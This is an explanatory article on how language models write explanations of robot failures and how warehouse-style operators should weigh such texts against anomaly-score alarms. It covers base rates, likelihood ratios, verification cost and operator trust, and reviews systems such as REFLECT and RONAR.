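# Language-model explanations of robot and agent failures, and how operators respond to the alarms they accompany

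## Robot alarms, anomaly scores and written explanations

Robots and software agents that work without constant supervision usually run alongside a monitor, a program that follows their sensor readings or internal state and alerts a person when something looks wrong. The alert has traditionally been a light, a sound or a number. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can now use the recorded history of a run to write a failure explanation, a few sentences on what failed, when and why, as Liu, Bahety and Song showed in *REFLECT* (2023). The explanation may be wrong, and it may or may not lead people to better decisions than the number alone.

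In a hypothetical example, a wheeled robot carrying boxes of parts through a warehouse stops halfway down aisle 6. A tone sounds in the control room, and an anomaly score of 0.87 appears on the screen of the operator, the person who receives the alarm and decides how to respond. A second version of the screen shows the same score and adds two sentences: "A pallet is blocking aisle 6. The robot is waiting because it found no free route around the pallet."

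*Embodied Hazard Mitigation using Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) describes a patrolling robot with a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text. The model produced an explanation or alert 2.5 to 25.2 seconds after the camera took a picture. An operator given both an anomaly score and a written explanation would probably see the score first and have to decide whether to wait for the explanation.

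The operator can intervene by taking over the controls or walking to the aisle, check first by opening the camera feed or reading the log, or dismiss the alarm and let the robot carry on. If the robot was only waiting for a forklift to pass, intervening means an unnecessary walk and a late delivery. If a wheel has jammed, dismissing the alarm leaves a stalled robot in the aisle, where the next one could run into it. Checking avoids both mistakes but takes time and effort (the verification cost), and the operator isn't watching the other robots in the meantime. A written explanation, unlike a bare score, can also lead an operator who is right to intervene to act on the wrong cause, for example by sending someone with a pallet truck to a robot with a broken sensor.

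Whether a false alarm or a miss is worse depends on the machine. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) contrasts lift doors with Auto GCAS, a system that takes control of a fighter aircraft to stop it from flying into the ground. An unnecessary takeover interrupts the mission, so Auto GCAS has to keep false alarms very rare, and pilots' trust in it depended on that. With lift doors, missing a person in the way is worse, because people can usually take the stairs if the doors stay open for no reason. Engineers do not always settle which error is worse, even for a single robot. Ho, Ginting and colleagues (2026), in *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection*, built a detector for a four-legged robot that reads gauges. In one place they call avoiding false alarms "more critical for safe deployment", and in another they prefer false alarms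 to misses. Any rule for when to intervene has to account for both the consequences of each error and the chance that the alarm is right.

### From score to alarm

An anomaly score measures how far a system's current behaviour departs from the behaviour the detector learned as normal. When the score crosses a threshold, the operator receives an alarm.

*SAFE* (2025) shows how a learned detector gets from one to the other. It works on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements, in this case those of a robot arm. At every time step such a model computes a long list of internal numbers on the way to its next movement. SAFE feeds these numbers into a second, very small network, which condenses the run so far into a single score *s*ₜ. In one of SAFE's two versions the score always lies between 0 and 1. The small network learns from complete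 runs that people have marked as successes or failures, and nobody has to mark the moment at which a run went wrong. (Strictly, this makes it a failure score, since an anomaly detector in the narrow sense learns only what normal runs look like. On the operator's screen the two look the same.)

A statistical method called conformal prediction sets the threshold using only the scores from successful runs. The threshold at time *t*, *δ*ₜ, is the average of those scores at that time plus a margin. The engineer picks an error level *α*, and the margin is wide enough that a new successful run stays under the threshold from start to finish with probability 1 − *α*. With *α* = 0.05, about one successful run in twenty sets off an alarm. When *s*ₜ exceeds *δ*ₜ, the robot abandons the task or a person takes over.

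A score of 0.87 means little without the limit that applies at that moment, since the same score can trigger an alarm at one point in a run and not at another. The guarantee covers false alarms, not failures that the score misses. It holds only while new runs resemble those used to set the limit, so even a freshly polished warehouse floor might invalidate it.

Other detectors keep the limit fixed. *RC-NF* (2026) uses a fixed limit for each task and passes some of its alarms to "a human operator or LLM-based planner". The gauge-reading robot of Ho and colleagues also uses fixed limits, and their results suggest how much detection depends on where the limits are set. Their best-balanced detector predicts the next camera frame and scores its own prediction error. With the limits at the 90th percentile of the scores from calibration runs, it recognised 91% of the anomalies in the test videos.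 With the same scores, it recognised 77% at the 95th percentile and none at the 100th.

A detector can rank runs almost perfectly and still give poor alarms. *Anomaly detection for generic failure monitoring in robotic assembly, screwing and manipulation* (2025) reports an AUROC above 0.98 on a cabling task, meaning that a randomly chosen failure scored higher than a randomly chosen normal stretch more than 98% of the time. The F1 score, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are correct, was still low because it depends on the alarm threshold.

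### How often an alarm is right

Signal detection theory, the standard framework for alarms, sorts every episode into one of four outcomes. If something fails, an alarm is a hit and silence is a miss. If nothing has failed or is about to fail, an alarm is a false alarm and silence is a correct rejection. The base rate is the share of episodes in which something fails.

Suppose that 1% of the warehouse robot's deliveries fail, that the detector catches 90% of these failures, and that it raises a false alarm in 5% of the deliveries that go well. Out of 10,000 deliveries:

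| | Delivery fails | Delivery goes well |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 90 hits | 495 false alarms |
| No alarm | 10 misses | 9,405 correct rejections |

The positive predictive value is the share of alarms that correspond to real failures:

PPV = (0.90 × 0.01) / (0.90 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) ≈ 0.15

About 15% of the alarms are real, so an operator who gets up for every alarm makes most of those trips for nothing. This happens even with a decent detector, because good deliveries outnumber failed ones by 99 to 1 and a small error rate on them produces more false alarms than real ones.

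Robot researchers mostly report the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, which they call the true-positive rate and the false-positive rate, according to the survey *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026). Neither figure depends on the base rate, so an operator can't judge from them how far to believe an alarm. Test sets tend to make alarms look more reliable than they would be in use, because researchers need plenty of failures to test on. The real-robot data for *SAFE* consist of 30 successes and 30 failures for each of 13 tasks. If half of the warehouse detector's cases were failures, as in that data, its alarms would be right 95% of the time.

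*MOON* (2026) reports alarm counts for simulated robots that follow written directions through buildings. An alarm makes the robot discard its visual history and start afresh, without alerting a human. In 1,839 episodes the detector raised 527 alarms, of which 152 were false, so 71% were real. This share is far higher than the warehouse detector's 15% because failures were much more common, at 36% of episodes. If each false alarm fell in an episode that would otherwise have succeeded, the detector caught only about 56% of failures and disturbed about 13% of successes, both worse than the warehouse detector's rates. At those rates, about 4% of its alarms would be real in a warehouse where 1% of deliveries fail.

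The same arithmetic applies to the 0.87 itself, which an operator could easily take for an 87% chance of failure. Suppose it really were an accurate probability, but in training data where half the runs failed. The odds are then about 6.7 to 1. With a base rate of 1% they shrink to 6.7 to 99, a chance of about 6%. (This is lower than 15% because alarms as a group include scores well above 0.87.)

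### Compliance and reliance

Operators can respond to alarms in two ways. Compliance is acting on an alarm when it sounds, as when the warehouse operator walks to aisle 6. Reliance is leaving the system alone while no alarm sounds, as when the same operator does paperwork during a quiet hour. In principle, false alarms should reduce only compliance, and misses should reduce only reliance.

Experiments do not support this. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, had 32 students keep a drifting target centred with a joystick while they watched a gauge for failures. One group had an aid that caught all 40 failures but also gave false alarms in 32 of the 40 trials without a failure. These students were worse at telling failures from normal trials than students with no aid. They also tracked the target worse than students with a perfect aid, even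 in trials with no failure and no alarm. Apparently they had stopped trusting the aid even when it was silent, though it never missed a failure. Its alarms were real 56% of the time, far more often than the warehouse detector's.

Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler found a similar asymmetry in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance in an Aided Visual Scanning Task* (2012). Sixty students searched blurred images for a digit, aided by red and green cues. The students showed reliance on the green cues when 95% of the red cues were right, but not when 75% were. The accuracy of the green cues had no detectable effect on how the students responded to the red ones.

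People can also distrust cues too much. Students in that study did worse than if they had just followed the cues, and Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, found the same among students who were poor at a sorting task and had a good classifier to help them. An explanation that only made operators more sceptical would therefore not always help. All three experiments used students on simple tasks in which 40% or 50% of trials contained a real signal, so they provide little evidence about how trained operators behave when failures are rare.

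In research on AI advice, "reliance" instead means accepting an AI system's output, and "overreliance" means accepting it when it is wrong. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026) describes a tired operator who ignores a display that repeatedly gives false alarms, and calls this "under-reliance". Alarm researchers would say that this operator has low compliance, and that their reliance may be normal.

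### What the two sentences explain

The text shown with an alarm may explain why the robot failed, why the detector raised the alarm, or why the agent chose its action. These three explanations can be quite different.

Suppose a technician later finds that there was no pallet in aisle 6. A sheet of plastic wrap hung from a shelf, the laser scanner registered it as a solid object, and the robot's map showed the aisle as closed. The planning software found no free route on that map, so the robot waited. The score rose because the robot had stood still for longer than in any successful run. The text on the screen was right about the agent's action, since the robot did wait because it had no free route, but it was wrong about the failure, which was a sensing error. It also gave no information about the flag.

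With some detectors, it is easy to find out what triggered a flag. *Multimodal Anomaly Detection with a Mixture-of-Experts* (Willibald, Sliwowski and Lee, 2025) combines a camera-based detector with one for forces and movements. The force and movement detector divides each current deviation by the largest one in the relevant part of its training data, and a ratio above 1 counts as an anomaly. An engineer can look up which ratio exceeded 1, but may still not know the cause. An excessive contact force could mean that the box was too heavy, the gripper was bent or somebody had moved the table. With SAFE, even the trigger is hard to identify, because the score is computed from internal numbers that have no names. A language model that sees only the camera images and the log would have to guess why SAFE raised the flag.

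The agent's reasons can be just as hidden. *MOON* tested what drives a navigating robot's choices by changing its inputs. In cases where a robot had just strayed from the route and its last move was forward, a planner that knew the shortest path would have continued forward 2% of the time. The robots' models did so 48% of the time. When the researchers erased the visual history but kept the current view, the models' figure fell to 11%. A history from a different scene hurt the robots' chances of recovery almost as much as their own history did. The robots seem to have kept going largely because they had a long history, whatever it contained. An explanation such as "The robot continued because the corridor ahead was clear" would sound sensible and might well describe the corridor correctly, but it would miss the cause.

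A faithful explanation names what actually produced the behaviour or the alarm, not just something that could have. A confabulated explanation is fluent, but its stated cause either has no support in the record or is not the real cause. "Confabulated" does not imply an intent to deceive. If the explanation blames a pallet that was never there, an operator can catch the error with one look at the camera feed. The error is harder to catch if there is a pallet in aisle 6 but the robot stopped because its battery protection had cut the motors. The camera shows the pallet, so the operator has it cleared, but the robot still does not move.

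A placebic explanation is worded as a reason but gives no information, even if it is true. An example is "The robot stopped because it met a condition that required it to stop." Experimenters use placebic explanations as a control. If operators respond to them as they do to real explanations, the content of the real ones cannot be what caused the response.

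## When an explanation should change an operator's decision

An alarm that is right 15% of the time, like the warehouse detector's, may or may not justify a walk to aisle 6. It depends on what each mistake costs. Let p be the probability that the robot has really failed, c_f the cost of a needless intervention and c_m the cost of ignoring a real failure. Intervening wastes c_f whenever nothing is wrong, so its average cost is (1 − p) × c_f. Dismissing the alarm has an average cost of p × c_m. Intervening is cheaper when

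p > c_f / (c_f + c_m)

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) models radiologists' decisions with the same rule, expressed in odds, so a radiologist should act on a suspected disease when the odds that it is present exceed c_f/c_m. The formula in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (Meyer and Kuchar, 2020) makes explicit that c_f and c_m each measure how much worse a wrong response is than the right one. If a jammed wheel needs a technician anyway, c_m includes only the extra harm from leaving the robot in the aisle, not the technician's time.

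If ignoring a failure is three times as bad as a needless walk, the operator should respond only when the alarm has more than a 25% chance of being right, so they should dismiss one that is right 15% of the time. If ignoring a failure is ten times as bad, a ratio that *Optimal Alarms for Vehicular Collision Detection* (2017) gives as an example for car crashes, the threshold is about 9% and the operator should respond to the same alarm.

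### The explanation as a second signal

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a signal should change somebody's mind. It is the probability of the signal if the robot has failed, divided by its probability if the robot is fine. The warehouse detector raises an alarm in 90% of failures and 5% of good deliveries, so its alarm has a ratio of 18. Multiplying the initial odds of failure, 1 to 99, by 18 gives 2 to 11, which is the same 15% chance of failure as before.

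An explanation changes the odds in the same way. Suppose a language model labels every alarm either "real fault" or "harmless cause", and writes "real fault" for 80% of the alarms that correspond to real failures and 20% of the false ones. A "real fault" label then multiplies the odds of a real failure by 4, from 2:11 to 8:11, which is a probability of about 42%. This is above the operator's threshold of 25%, so the operator should now walk to the aisle.

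Suppose instead that a worse model writes "real fault" for 40% of alarms whether or not anything has failed. The ratio is then 1 and the probability stays at 15%, so the operator should still dismiss the alarm. An operator who mistakenly believes the ratio is 4 will estimate the probability at 42% and respond to the alarm.

The 10,000 deliveries in the warehouse example produced 585 alarms, of which 90 were real. The table shows the total loss from handling them, counting one needless intervention as 1.

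| How the operator decides | c_m = 3c_f | c_m = 10c_f |
|---|---|---|
| Best response to the alarm alone | 270 (dismiss all) | 495 (intervene every time) |
| Follows a text with a ratio of 4 | 153 | 279 |
| Follows a worthless text as if its ratio were 4 | 360 | 738 |

The good text cuts the cost by more than 40% in both columns. The worthless text raises it by a third in the left column, mostly because of needless walks, and by about half in the right column.

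The damage in the right-hand column comes from false reassurance. Each alarm has a 15% chance of being real, so an operator with a threshold of 9% should answer every one. But an operator who thinks "harmless cause" is four times as common among false alarms as among real ones will lower that probability to about 4% after reading it, and ignore the alarm. The worthless model writes "harmless cause" for 60% of alarms, so this operator ignores 54 of the 90 real failures, all of which they would have attended to if they had seen only the alarm.

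An informative explanation can still be too weak to change an operator's decision. To raise odds of 2 to 11 above a probability threshold of 25%, it needs a likelihood ratio of more than about 1.8. If the ratio is 1.5, the operator should still dismiss the alarm.

The ratio does not depend on how convincing the text sounds. "Wheel 2 has jammed" has a ratio of 1 if the model writes it as often for healthy robots as for broken ones. A placebic explanation has a ratio of 1 by design. The operator therefore needs to know something about the text's track record. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) points out that people who know nothing about how an AI's output relates to the truth have no basis for judging its explanations either. To help them, the text would have to state the probability of failure directly.

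### What a text can add to a score

The model writes its text from the robot's recorded history, and this limits what the text can contribute. The data processing inequality, a basic result of information theory, holds that processing data cannot increase the information they carry about something else. If F is whether the robot has failed, H the recorded history and T a text computed from H alone, then

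I(T; F) ≤ I(H; F)

where I, the mutual information, measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Guo and colleagues prove the counterpart for decisions. A perfectly rational person who already has the input data and the AI's prediction gains nothing from an explanation computed from the two.

The inequality applies only "in the absence of additional information sources" (*Divergence, Entropy, Information*, 2017). A language model has such a source in the general knowledge from its training. That knowledge may include the fact that a motor drawing full current without turning is probably blocked, even if the robot's log never says so. The text can therefore carry no more information than the history and this background knowledge contain together.

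A robot's log can contain far more information than the operator sees. An anomaly score reduces thousands of readings to a single number. Two robots could both score 0.87 because they have stood still for too long. In one log, the motors are off and the scanner has detected an obstacle. In the other, a motor is drawing full current but its wheel isn't turning. A one-sentence explanation can tell the operator which of these has happened.

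An operator with the full log could in principle work out what went wrong alone, but it might take half an hour. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this gap with an encrypted message. Someone with unlimited computing power can learn as much from the encrypted text as from the plain text, but for any real reader, decryption creates "usable information". *Data Checklist* (2024) describes the effect more cautiously, saying that processing creates no new information and only makes existing information easier to use. A good failure explanation would make the information in a log easier to use in the same way.

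Before writing an explanation, we can estimate the most that any explanation could achieve. Guo and colleagues compare a rational agent who has all the input data with one who knows only the base rate. In their example of deciding whether to order a biopsy, having all the data improved the expected result by about 25%. Four common types of explanation, on their own, contained much less of the useful information than the data did. In the left-hand column of the warehouse table, even a perfect explanation could save no more than 270. If the robot does not record its motor current or anything else that distinguishes a jam from a wait, an explanation that mentions a jammed wheel is a guess.

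### Making it cheaper to check

An explanation can also help by showing the operator where to look, even if it doesn't change the probability of failure. Suppose checking costs k and always reveals whether the robot has failed. Checking is then the best choice when k is smaller than both the average cost of dismissing, p × c_m, and the average cost of intervening, (1 − p) × c_f. For the 15% alarm with c_m = 3c_f, k must be below about 0.46c_f.

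If checking an alarm means searching the log, at a cost of 0.6c_f, the operator's best choice is still to dismiss it. If the text names the wheel and a glance at the camera can confirm or rule out the fault, at a cost of 0.1c_f, the operator should check every time. Checking all 585 alarms then costs about 59c_f, compared with 153c_f for an operator who only followed the text with a ratio of 4.

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that overreliance depends on how people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer, or of doing the task themselves, against the ease of accepting it. In many earlier experiments, checking the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task, so people had little reason to check. Their theory predicts that explanations reduce overreliance more when the task is hard,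 when the explanation is easy to check and when a correct answer pays more. It also predicts that people value explanations more in the first two cases.

They tested this in five studies with 731 people recruited online, who had to find which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people had managed alone in a pilot. Some participants also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze. On mazes of 10 by 10 and 25 by 25 squares, the highlighted path did not detectably change overreliance, meaning how often people accepted wrong suggestions. On mazes of 50 by 50 squares, it reduced overreliance. The researchers had expected a reduction on the 25 by 25 mazes too, so the effect may need a larger saving in effort than they assumed. In the later studies, easier explanations and higher pay both reduced overreliance, as predicted.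 The harder explanations included directions in words ("left, up, right, up"), so text is not always the easiest form to check.

Whenever the AI was wrong in these mazes, its path went through a wall, so anyone who followed the path could see the mistake. A confabulated explanation of a robot failure may have no such visible flaw.

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that explanations help decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the AI's answer. They list 29 comparisons from published experiments and judged that the explanation did not allow verification in 24 of them. In 21 of those 24, the team of person and AI did not beat both the person alone and the AI alone. In the other three it did, but so did teams given only the AI's answer and confidence score. In the five comparisons where people could verify the answer, the team beat both. The pattern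 is striking, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations counted as verifiable after the results were public. Beating both is also a stricter standard than the one that matters for an alarm, where an explanation only has to improve on the confidence score.

Their account helps show how a check can mislead. An AI can be wrong for a believable reason, as with the pallet that was real but had not stopped the robot, and the camera then seems to confirm the wrong cause. An AI can also be right for the wrong reason. If the text blames a pallet and the camera shows an empty aisle, the operator may dismiss the alarm even though a wheel has jammed. Fok and Weld call their maze example "one-sided" because seeing that a path goes through a wall proves that path wrong but doesn't rule out another way out. Similarly, a wrong explanation is only weak evidence that the alarm is false.

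Fok and Weld consider verifiability more important than faithfulness for a single decision. Suppose the detector's score rose because the robot stood still, but the explanation attributes the alarm to a jammed wheel, which the detector could not register. The explanation is unfaithful, but it is still useful if the camera shows the jam. Faithfulness matters more over time, since operators who know what sets off the detector can learn when to trust its alarms.

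Guo and colleagues argue that an explanation doesn't have to be verifiable to help, because information that reveals little about the case at hand can still lead people to make better use of what they know. For example, a note that half of last week's alarms in aisle 6 were false doesn't verify anything about today's alarm, but it might lead the operator to trust the camera over the score. This seems right, though such a note is a track record rather than an explanation of a particular failure. When an operator reads "Wheel 2 has jammed" from a model whose ratio they don't know, a quick check is still the best protection.

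### Trust and attention

So far we have assumed that the operator either knows the right likelihood ratio or guesses it. Psychologists describe the guess as trust. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. It distinguishes trust from reliance, which means using the automation, including acting on its alarms. Reliance also depends on workload, self-confidence and effort. For example, an operator may trust the text completely but not have time to act on it.

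Lee and See call trust well calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. An operator overtrusts a worthless text by treating it as if its ratio were 4, and distrusts a text with a ratio of 4 by ignoring it. Trust can also be too coarse, which Lee and See would call poor resolution. A model's texts might be excellent on jammed wheels and useless on sensor faults, and an operator who trusts both moderately will trust the first too little and the second too much. Lee and See also describe trust that distinguishes between parts of a system. If a text attributes a failure to a pallet that doesn't exist, the operator has reason to discount the next text but not the next alarm, because the detector and the language model are separate programs. An operator who sees only one screen could easily discount both.

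The wording may also influence operators, although making it more confident or tentative doesn't change the likelihood ratio. Lee and See cite research in which people with dominant personalities preferred computers that used phrases such as "You should definitely do this", while submissive people preferred "Perhaps you should do this".

More trust can help even when the explanation is empty. In data that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, highlighting random words raised people's accuracy at spotting fake hotel reviews by 7 percentage points, compared with 10 for highlighting the words that had mattered to the AI and 8 for showing similar reviews. Fok and Weld suspect that in experiments like this one, where the AI is much better than the people, explanations may simply persuade people to follow it. Persuading operators to follow an alarm would be harmful if the alarm were right 15% of the time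 and the threshold for acting were 25%.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reports that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and their manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (Wickens, Clegg and colleagues) distinguishes complacency, where the automation gives no advice and the person misses the problem, from automation bias, where the advice is wrong and the person follows it. If an explanation wrongly gives a harmless cause and the operator accepts it, that is automation bias, but the result looks like complacency because nobody goes to the broken robot in the aisle.

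When an operator is watching ten robots, each minute spent checking one is a minute away from the other nine, which raises k and makes a check less worthwhile. An explanation that makes checking much faster is then more valuable, but the operator is also more likely to leave a wrong explanation unchecked.

### Operators are not ideal, and the signals overlap

The threshold rule assumes that operators update their beliefs correctly and weigh missed failures against wasted walks as their employer does. An operator who is blamed for every missed failure but never for a wasted walk will sensibly use a lower threshold than the company would choose.

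Meyer and Kuchar review experiments in which people adjusted to reliable cues in the right direction but by too little. In some of these experiments, people responded even to warnings that had no connection with the state of the system. If operators treat explanations in the same way, they will give good ones too little weight and worthless ones too much. An operator who underweights a good explanation can still make the right decision. For example, one who treats a ratio of 4 as 2 still arrives at 27%, just above the 25% threshold.

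Meyer and Kuchar also calculated how much a person can gain from an aid that gives only a yes or a no. They measured how well the person and the aid each tell signals from noise as d′, the distance between the means of the signal and noise distributions in standard deviations. If both have a d′ of 1, they can reach about 1.3 together. If the aid's d′ is only 0.5, they can reach at most about 1.08. Overtrusting a weak aid can make the person perform worse than with no aid, whereas undertrusting it lowers performance very little. This favours some scepticism towards an explanation of unknown quality, provided that the operator already has a decent view of the robot.

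These figures assume that the person and the aid have independent information, but a score and a text computed from the same log are not independent. The experiment by Agarwal and colleagues suggests that even experts handle such overlap badly. They gave 227 radiologists chest X-rays, with or without predictions from an AI that was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. On average, the predictions did not improve the diagnoses, but the patients' clinical histories, which the AI had not used, did. In the best-fitting model, the radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight and treated it as independent of their own reading, although both came partly from the same image. The researchers' analysis implies that AI help would still be beneficial if radiologists only gave it too little weight, but that ignoring the overlap can make it harmful in some cases. The radiologists' diagnoses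 did get worse when the AI was uncertain.

Because of the overlap, an explanation that is worthless after an alarm can still score well in tests. Suppose engineers test a language model on all 10,000 deliveries and find that it writes "real fault" for 80% of the failures and only 4% of the good deliveries, a ratio of 20. But the same scanner errors cause both the detector's false alarms and the language model's mistakes, so all 396 of the model's mistakes on good deliveries fall among the 495 false alarms. After an alarm, the model writes "real fault" for 80% of the false alarms. It also does so for 80% of the real ones, if it writes "real fault" equally often for failures the detector catches and failures it misses. The ratio among alarms is then 1. An operator who multiplies the odds by 20 will believe there is a 78% chance of failure when it is still 15%. The operator needs the ratio among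 alarms, which a test on ordinary runs does not measure.

### Predictions for experiments

If operators use the content of an explanation, an informative text should lead them to intervene more often on real failures and less often on false alarms. If they respond only to the presence of an explanation, their interventions should go up on both or down on both. Experimenters can separate these effects by comparing correct texts with placebic ones, which carry no information, or with texts from a different run, as long as they count both missed failures and needless interventions. A worthless text should mainly cause needless interventions if it sounds alarming and missed failures if it sounds reassuring.

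The verification-cost account predicts that explanations will help most when operators would otherwise have to search for the cause and the explanation points to something they can check quickly. It predicts that explanations will help less, and might do harm, when wrong ones name causes that pass the same check. It also predicts that busier operators will check less and accept more wrong explanations. If operators ignore overlap between sources of information, as the radiologists did, they will give about as much weight to an explanation based on the detector's own data as to one based on a separate camera, even though the separate camera can add more information.

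Whether an explanation should change the operator's decision also depends on the failure rate in the experiment. If half the runs fail, a "harmless cause" text with a ratio of 1/4 only lowers the chance that the warehouse detector's alarm is real from 95% to 82%. An ideal operator with a 25% threshold would therefore intervene regardless of the text. Such an experiment could show that a text misleads people, but it could hardly show that a good text improves their decision to intervene.

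Counting mistakes after the fact can also mislead. An operator who correctly acts on a 42% chance of failure will find nothing wrong 58% of the time, and a study that measures only overreliance would count each of these cases against the operator. Fok and Weld call this outcome-graded reliance and prefer to judge people by whether their strategy was right given what they could know. For alarms, that means comparing the total loss from operators' decisions when they see the explanation with the total loss when they see only the score.

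## How language models turn robot histories into failure explanations

A robot's history is mostly video, sound and joint readings, so many systems that write failure explanations first convert part of it into text, then ask a language model what went wrong. How much an operator can learn from the answer depends on what information the text keeps and on the question, which often states that something has failed.

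### How REFLECT works

REFLECT (Liu et al., 2023) used GPT-4, so its scores are out of date, but its design is easy to follow and researchers still use its test cases. REFLECT builds three summaries of each run, each shorter than the one before.

The first summary covers the whole run. An object detector labels what the camera sees, and a depth sensor locates each object in space. Geometric rules then turn these positions into relations. For example, one object counts as "inside" another if more than half of its points lie within the other's outline. For objects whose state can change, such as taps, another model compares the picture with a list of possible states and picks the closest match. The result is a scene graph, a network of objects linked by relations such as "pot inside sink". It includes only objects that are part of the task or close to one that is.

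REFLECT treats sound in a similar way. It cuts the recording into clips that are louder than a threshold and gives each clip the closest label from a fixed list, such as "water runs in sink" or "something drops". A sound that isn't on the list still gets one of these labels. In the warehouse, REFLECT might label the squeal of a jammed wheel as running water.

The second summary keeps only key frames, which are the moments when the scene graph changes, a sound starts or stops, or the robot finishes a subgoal (one step of its plan, such as "put pot in sink"). A template turns each key frame into a line of text with the time, the robot's action, and what the camera and microphone picked up. The third summary keeps only the last frame of each subgoal.

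GPT-4 then checks in order whether the robot achieved each subgoal, answering "yes" or "no". At the first "no", REFLECT gives it the key frames up to that point and prompts it to explain what happened and why. If every answer is "yes", REFLECT treats the plan itself as wrong. It then gives GPT-4 the plan, the final state of the room and the goal, and prompts it to find the mistake.

In one simulated run, a robot had to boil water. It filled a pot at the sink and picked it up at 34 seconds. At 36 seconds, the record includes "something drops" and shows an empty gripper. The robot still drove to the stove and tried to put the pot on a burner at 44 seconds. GPT-4 answered "yes" for the first five subgoals and "no" for the sixth. After reading the key frames, it explained that the robot could not put the pot down at 44 seconds because it had dropped it at 36 seconds. A version of REFLECT that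 used only the third summary could tell that the gripper was empty at the end, but not that the pot had fallen.

This explanation is useful because it directs the operator to a moment eight seconds before the visible failure. But it doesn't explain why the gripper let go, since a weak grip and a wet handle would leave the same lines in the record. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their summaries are less effective for failures of low-level control.

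### How often REFLECT was right

Liu and colleagues tested REFLECT on RoboFail, their own collection of 130 failures. In 100 of them, a simulated robot attempted one of ten household tasks and failed because the researchers had inserted a fault. In the other 30, a person steered a real robot arm around a toy kitchen and acted out the failure. Six people compared REFLECT's explanations with the correct ones and decided by majority vote whether each was right.

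The table shows the percentage of correct explanations. In an execution failure, the robot fails to complete a step of its plan, and in a planning failure, the plan is wrong.

| Version | Simulated, execution | Simulated, planning | Real, execution | Real, planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full REFLECT | 88.4 | 84.2 | 68.8 | 78.6 |
| No check of each subgoal | 46.5 | 61.4 | 43.8 | 71.4 |
| Third summary only | 76.7 | 71.9 | 56.3 | 71.4 |
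| Language model writes the summary | 55.8 | 57.9 | 37.5 | 64.3 |

Checking each subgoal first helped most with simulated execution failures, where it nearly doubled the score. The real-robot percentages match only 16 execution failures and 14 planning failures, so the gap between 78.6% and 71.4% is a single explanation.

In the simulations, REFLECT took the identity and state of every object directly from the simulator, so it never misidentified one. Its simulated scores therefore measure how well GPT-4 reasons from a correct record. With the real robot, REFLECT used ordinary detectors, and Liu and colleagues attribute the lower scores to the detectors' errors. Sound helped make up for poor vision. Without sound, the score for real execution failures fell from 68.8% to 50%.

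REFLECT was better at finding the time of a failure than its cause. For the real execution failures, it identified the right time in 15 of 16 cases and gave a correct explanation in 11. So in at least four cases it identified the right time but did not explain the failure correctly. Someone who watches the video may miss such a mistake, as they might with the pallet that was real but had not stopped the robot.

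Liu and colleagues also passed the explanations to a planning program that had to complete the task after a failure. In simulation, it succeeded after 79.1% of execution failures with an explanation and 41.9% without one. For planning failures, the figures were 80.7% and 56.1%. The explanations evidently contained information that the planner could use. An operator facing an alarm has a harder job because they must also judge whether the run has failed, which the planner was told.

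### How RONAR works

In *I Can Tell What I Am Doing*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2024) describe RONAR, a system that comments on a robot's run as it happens. They built it for a home robot with wheels and one arm.

RONAR first selects which moments to write about. Five times a second, it measures how much the camera image is changing and how much the robot's joints and base are moving. It adds up any amounts by which these measurements exceed their averages for the task. When the total reaches a threshold, RONAR records a key event and resets the total. It also records a key event whenever the robot moves to another stage of its plan.

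For each key event, RONAR produces three summaries:

- The environment summary lists nearby objects with their distances and directions.
- The internal summary puts joint readings into words, such as "My arm is mostly retracted and not moving much."
- The planning summary gives the task, the current step and how the earlier steps turned out.

A language model turns these summaries and its own earlier comments into a new comment, in one of three modes. Debug mode includes every number and part name. Info mode gives a few sentences without numbers. Alert mode includes only what needs the user's attention, so its output is closest to the two sentences on the warehouse operator's screen. In this mode the language model also acts as a second detector, because it selects what to report.

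The internal summary can reveal failures that the camera misses. In one run, the robot's extended arm hit a chair that was out of view. RONAR used the joint readings and the robot's movement to report that the arm was extended and the robot was turning right, and to warn of an obstruction.

Wang and colleagues tested RONAR on 70 runs of four household tasks. The main text counts 76 failures in these runs, but the appendix lists 73 (12 in navigation, 7 in detection and 54 in manipulation). Human experts compared the explanations with reference answers. RONAR's accuracy was about 11% higher than that of both REFLECT and a language model given the raw data directly, and 29% higher than that of a vision-language model given the raw data. All of them used GPT-4o. The comparison with REFLECT is not entirely fair, because the home robot had no microphone and REFLECT had to work without sound. Wang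 and colleagues also tested whether RONAR helped people to find failures.

### How compression can lose the failure

Runs in RONAR's dataset average about 1,000 frames, too many to describe one by one. Wang and colleagues measured how many frames RONAR keeps at different thresholds, and how often it keeps one within 1.5 seconds of a failure.

| Setting | Frames kept per run | Failures captured |
|---|---|---|
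| Keep everything | 1,018 | 100% |
| Threshold 5 | 251 | 74% |
| Threshold 20 | 87 | 66% |
| Threshold 80 (used in RONAR) | 30 | 62% |
| Changes of plan stage only | 12 | 57% |

At the setting RONAR uses, 38% of failures have no key event near them. A later frame may still show the result, such as a cup on the floor, but the language model then has to infer the cause from it. Lowering the threshold reduces the number of missed failures only slowly, and RONAR still misses a quarter of them when it keeps a quarter of all frames.

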